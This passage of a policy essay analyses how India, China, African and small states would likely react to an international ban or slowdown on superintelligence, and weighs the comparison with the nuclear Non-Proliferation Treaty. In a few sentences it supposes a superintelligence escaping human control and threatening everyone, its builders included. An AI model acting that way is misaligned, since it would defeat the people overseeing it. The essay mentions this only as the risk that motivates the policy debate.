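India would probably accept a ban on superintelligence itself, since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every member alike. But it would object to the cap on training. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, told the UN in September 2026 that each nation has a right to develop its own models, and India's largest models are already near the draft's limit. India's preference for talks where it has a veto suggests it would want a seat on whatever body ran the ban.

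China is harder to predict. It abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, and both sets of rules would have limited its own forces. But its government wants AI under firm human control, and a ceiling that applied equally to the United States would end a race in which China is behind. China would surely refuse to stop before American companies did. It is unclear whether it would admit inspectors.

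Small states would have the least to give up. Barbados, Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and Barbados asked at the UN for rules that every state could shape. But having no AI industry doesn't guarantee support. Fiji abstained in 2024, along with China and India.

Judging by what the ministers from Barbados and the Congo said in 2026, a deal written by the United States and China would offend nearly all other governments. Many might sign anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and about 190 states eventually joined. In return, states without nuclear weapons received promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament, among other things. African and small states would probably seek a similar bargain over computing power and models, and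 they could take their demands from the Group of 77's speeches since 2023.

India refused that nuclear bargain, which is the best reason to expect it to refuse an AI deal in which it had no say. Its position is stronger now than it was in 1968, so the two powers might offer it a seat. China would presumably defend a deal it had helped to write, although it would have to justify that deal to the countries it has told that a few states should not decide. It has changed sides before, staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades and then joining in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

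China would object most to a slowdown designed to protect the American lead. Its ambassadors have complained about exclusive clubs since 2023, and Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace with tighter limits on China's chips. China's suspicion is easy to understand given American policy. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a July 2025 executive order that aimed to secure American technological dominance by spreading American AI and standards abroad.

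The evidence for how African and small states would read such a restriction is Pakistan's remark about gatekeeping, which is suggestive but comes from a close partner of China. A slower pace would not in itself hurt countries without frontier companies. If the leaders release new models more slowly, other countries have longer to learn to use the existing ones, and the gap may narrow. Their governments would object to the measures that come with the slower pace, such as chip controls and rules against training on other models' outputs. A government like South Africa's could welcome independent evaluators inside American companies and still reject the other measures.

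India might be torn. It has criticised rules that protect those already ahead for decades, but in February 2026 it joined the American-led alliance on chip supply chains. If "allies" included India, it would have good practical reasons to put up with the arrangement, as it did when it joined export-control groups that had once restricted it.

If the companies closest to building superintelligence could continue while others were denied models and chips, governments would have good reason to call the policy exclusion rather than a restriction on superintelligence. Reactions to the American cut-off of June 2026 are the best evidence of how governments would respond, though few came from governments themselves. India's official response suggests that it would try to build its own models while bargaining for access. China would offer its own models as the alternative. Many small states would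 notice little at first, because few of their institutions depend on the newest models.

These inferences vary in strength. China would almost certainly oppose a slowdown that protects the American lead, because its officials have rejected the same idea many times. African governments would probably support a universal ban, but this is untested, since they have not yet voted on a measure that would require them to accept foreign inspectors or give up a data centre. The entries for small states are the least certain, because they cover dozens of countries that seldom speak about AI in detail.

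### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

Indian commentators have compared the American cut-off with the restrictions that followed India's 1974 nuclear test, and world leaders often make nuclear comparisons too. South Korea's president told the Security Council in 2025 that managing nuclear weapons had been the UN's main concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center. Guterres has pointed to the channels Cold War rivals set up to avoid a catastrophe. He was praising cooperation between rivals, while Indian critics are thinking of the countries that such cooperation excluded.

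If the restriction froze existing models in place, the division into haves and have-nots would carry over to AI. The companies with the strongest models would keep them, much as the first five nuclear powers kept their weapons.

Selective enforcement is also a fair worry. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the treaty. Israel has never joined, and most outside experts believe it has nuclear weapons. India won its 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules largely because of American support. The governments of Iran or Nigeria could reasonably expect a restriction on AI to be enforced more strictly against countries without powerful allies. The draft by Scher and colleagues does little to reassure them, since it allows force against violators but lets the United States or China veto an inspection.

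The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty fails for a ban on superintelligence itself, because nobody has superintelligence. When the treaty opened for signature, five countries already had nuclear weapons and meant to keep them. A ban on superintelligence could treat all states the same from its first day, because no state would have to be recognised as an exception. The comparison would hold if governments drew the line just below today's frontier models, because the states that already have such models would become a privileged group.

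Another difference is that a nuclear weapon does not act on its own and protects its owner, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten its builders along with everyone else. The leading states would therefore have their own reasons to stop. This should make a restriction look less like a trick, but only to governments that believe the danger is real. A negotiator who thinks the danger is science fiction will see a rich country asking others to stay behind for a reason that makes no sense, and can quote Trump's "hoax" remark in support.

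A country with no AI industry can have an interest in a ban without settling that argument. Lesotho would suffer with everyone else if superintelligence escaped control, and if it didn't, a few American or Chinese organisations would hold more power over Lesotho than any empire has had. Bengio raised both dangers with the Security Council in 2025, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A ban would hurt Lesotho mainly if the builders would otherwise have kept control and shared the benefits widely, and the record on vaccines and chips gives it little reason to expect that. No African government seems to have made this argument at the UN, although Sierra Leone's foreign minister came close.

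The comparison also understates what countries might lose under a restriction. A country can give up nuclear weapons and lose very little that its people use, but the training run that brings an AI system nearer to superintelligence also makes it better at diagnosis and translation. The negotiators of 1968 could promise peaceful nuclear technology as compensation because inspectors could mostly tell a power station from a bomb factory. Inspectors would find it harder to separate peaceful AI from dangerous AI, so a similar promise would be harder to keep without weakening the ban.

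### Other explanations for what governments say

The speeches and votes might be weaker evidence about fairness than they seem, because governments could be indifferent. In September 2026, 66 of the 194 statements did not mention AI, and voting for a resolution on autonomous weapons takes a diplomat a few seconds. An indifferent government would support a restriction as long as it imposed no burden, and then neglect to enforce it. The lack of enforcement would hardly matter in a country with no large clusters, but it would matter in South Africa or Indonesia.

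Hopes of growth explain a good deal more. In August 2026 the World Bank said that AI could help developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, connections and skills, according to The Straits Times. A finance minister who believes that will resist almost any slowdown. The International Monetary Fund is more cautious and expects AI to add about 4% to the economy of sub-Saharan Africa over the next decade under the right circumstances, or roughly 0.4% a year. Most of that would presumably come from using systems that exist or soon will, so a ban on superintelligence need not prevent much of it. But ministers who hear the word "ban" are unlikely to make that distinction.

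Some of the talk about fairness is also bargaining, since governments that expect money have a reason to emphasise how far behind they are. The Congolese prime minister supported a fund for capacity building and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals including cobalt, which her country has in abundance. South Africa's foreign minister also linked AI to minerals, and Bangladesh's prime minister wanted technology transfer and affordable access. When Guterres proposed his AI fund in Delhi, he warned that countries without investment risked being "logged out of the AI age", according to The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026).

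Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because African governments spent years voting for rules on autonomous weapons and helping to ban nuclear weapons without being offered money to do so. An interest in money also doesn't make the complaint about representation insincere, just as a trade union that asks for higher wages and a seat on the board usually wants both.

Most of these governments are not following China either. In 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. China abstained and Russia voted against it, but no African government did either. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping may partly reflect its friendship with China, but Barbados and Belize made their demands without signing China's AI treaty.

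Public opinion might lead governments to a different position. Pollsters who survey poorer countries mostly ask how people feel about AI in daily life, and someone who is excited about a translation app may still not want a company in California to build a machine that nobody can control. Until pollsters ask people in Lagos or Dhaka about superintelligence itself, their governments' speeches are poor evidence of public opinion there.
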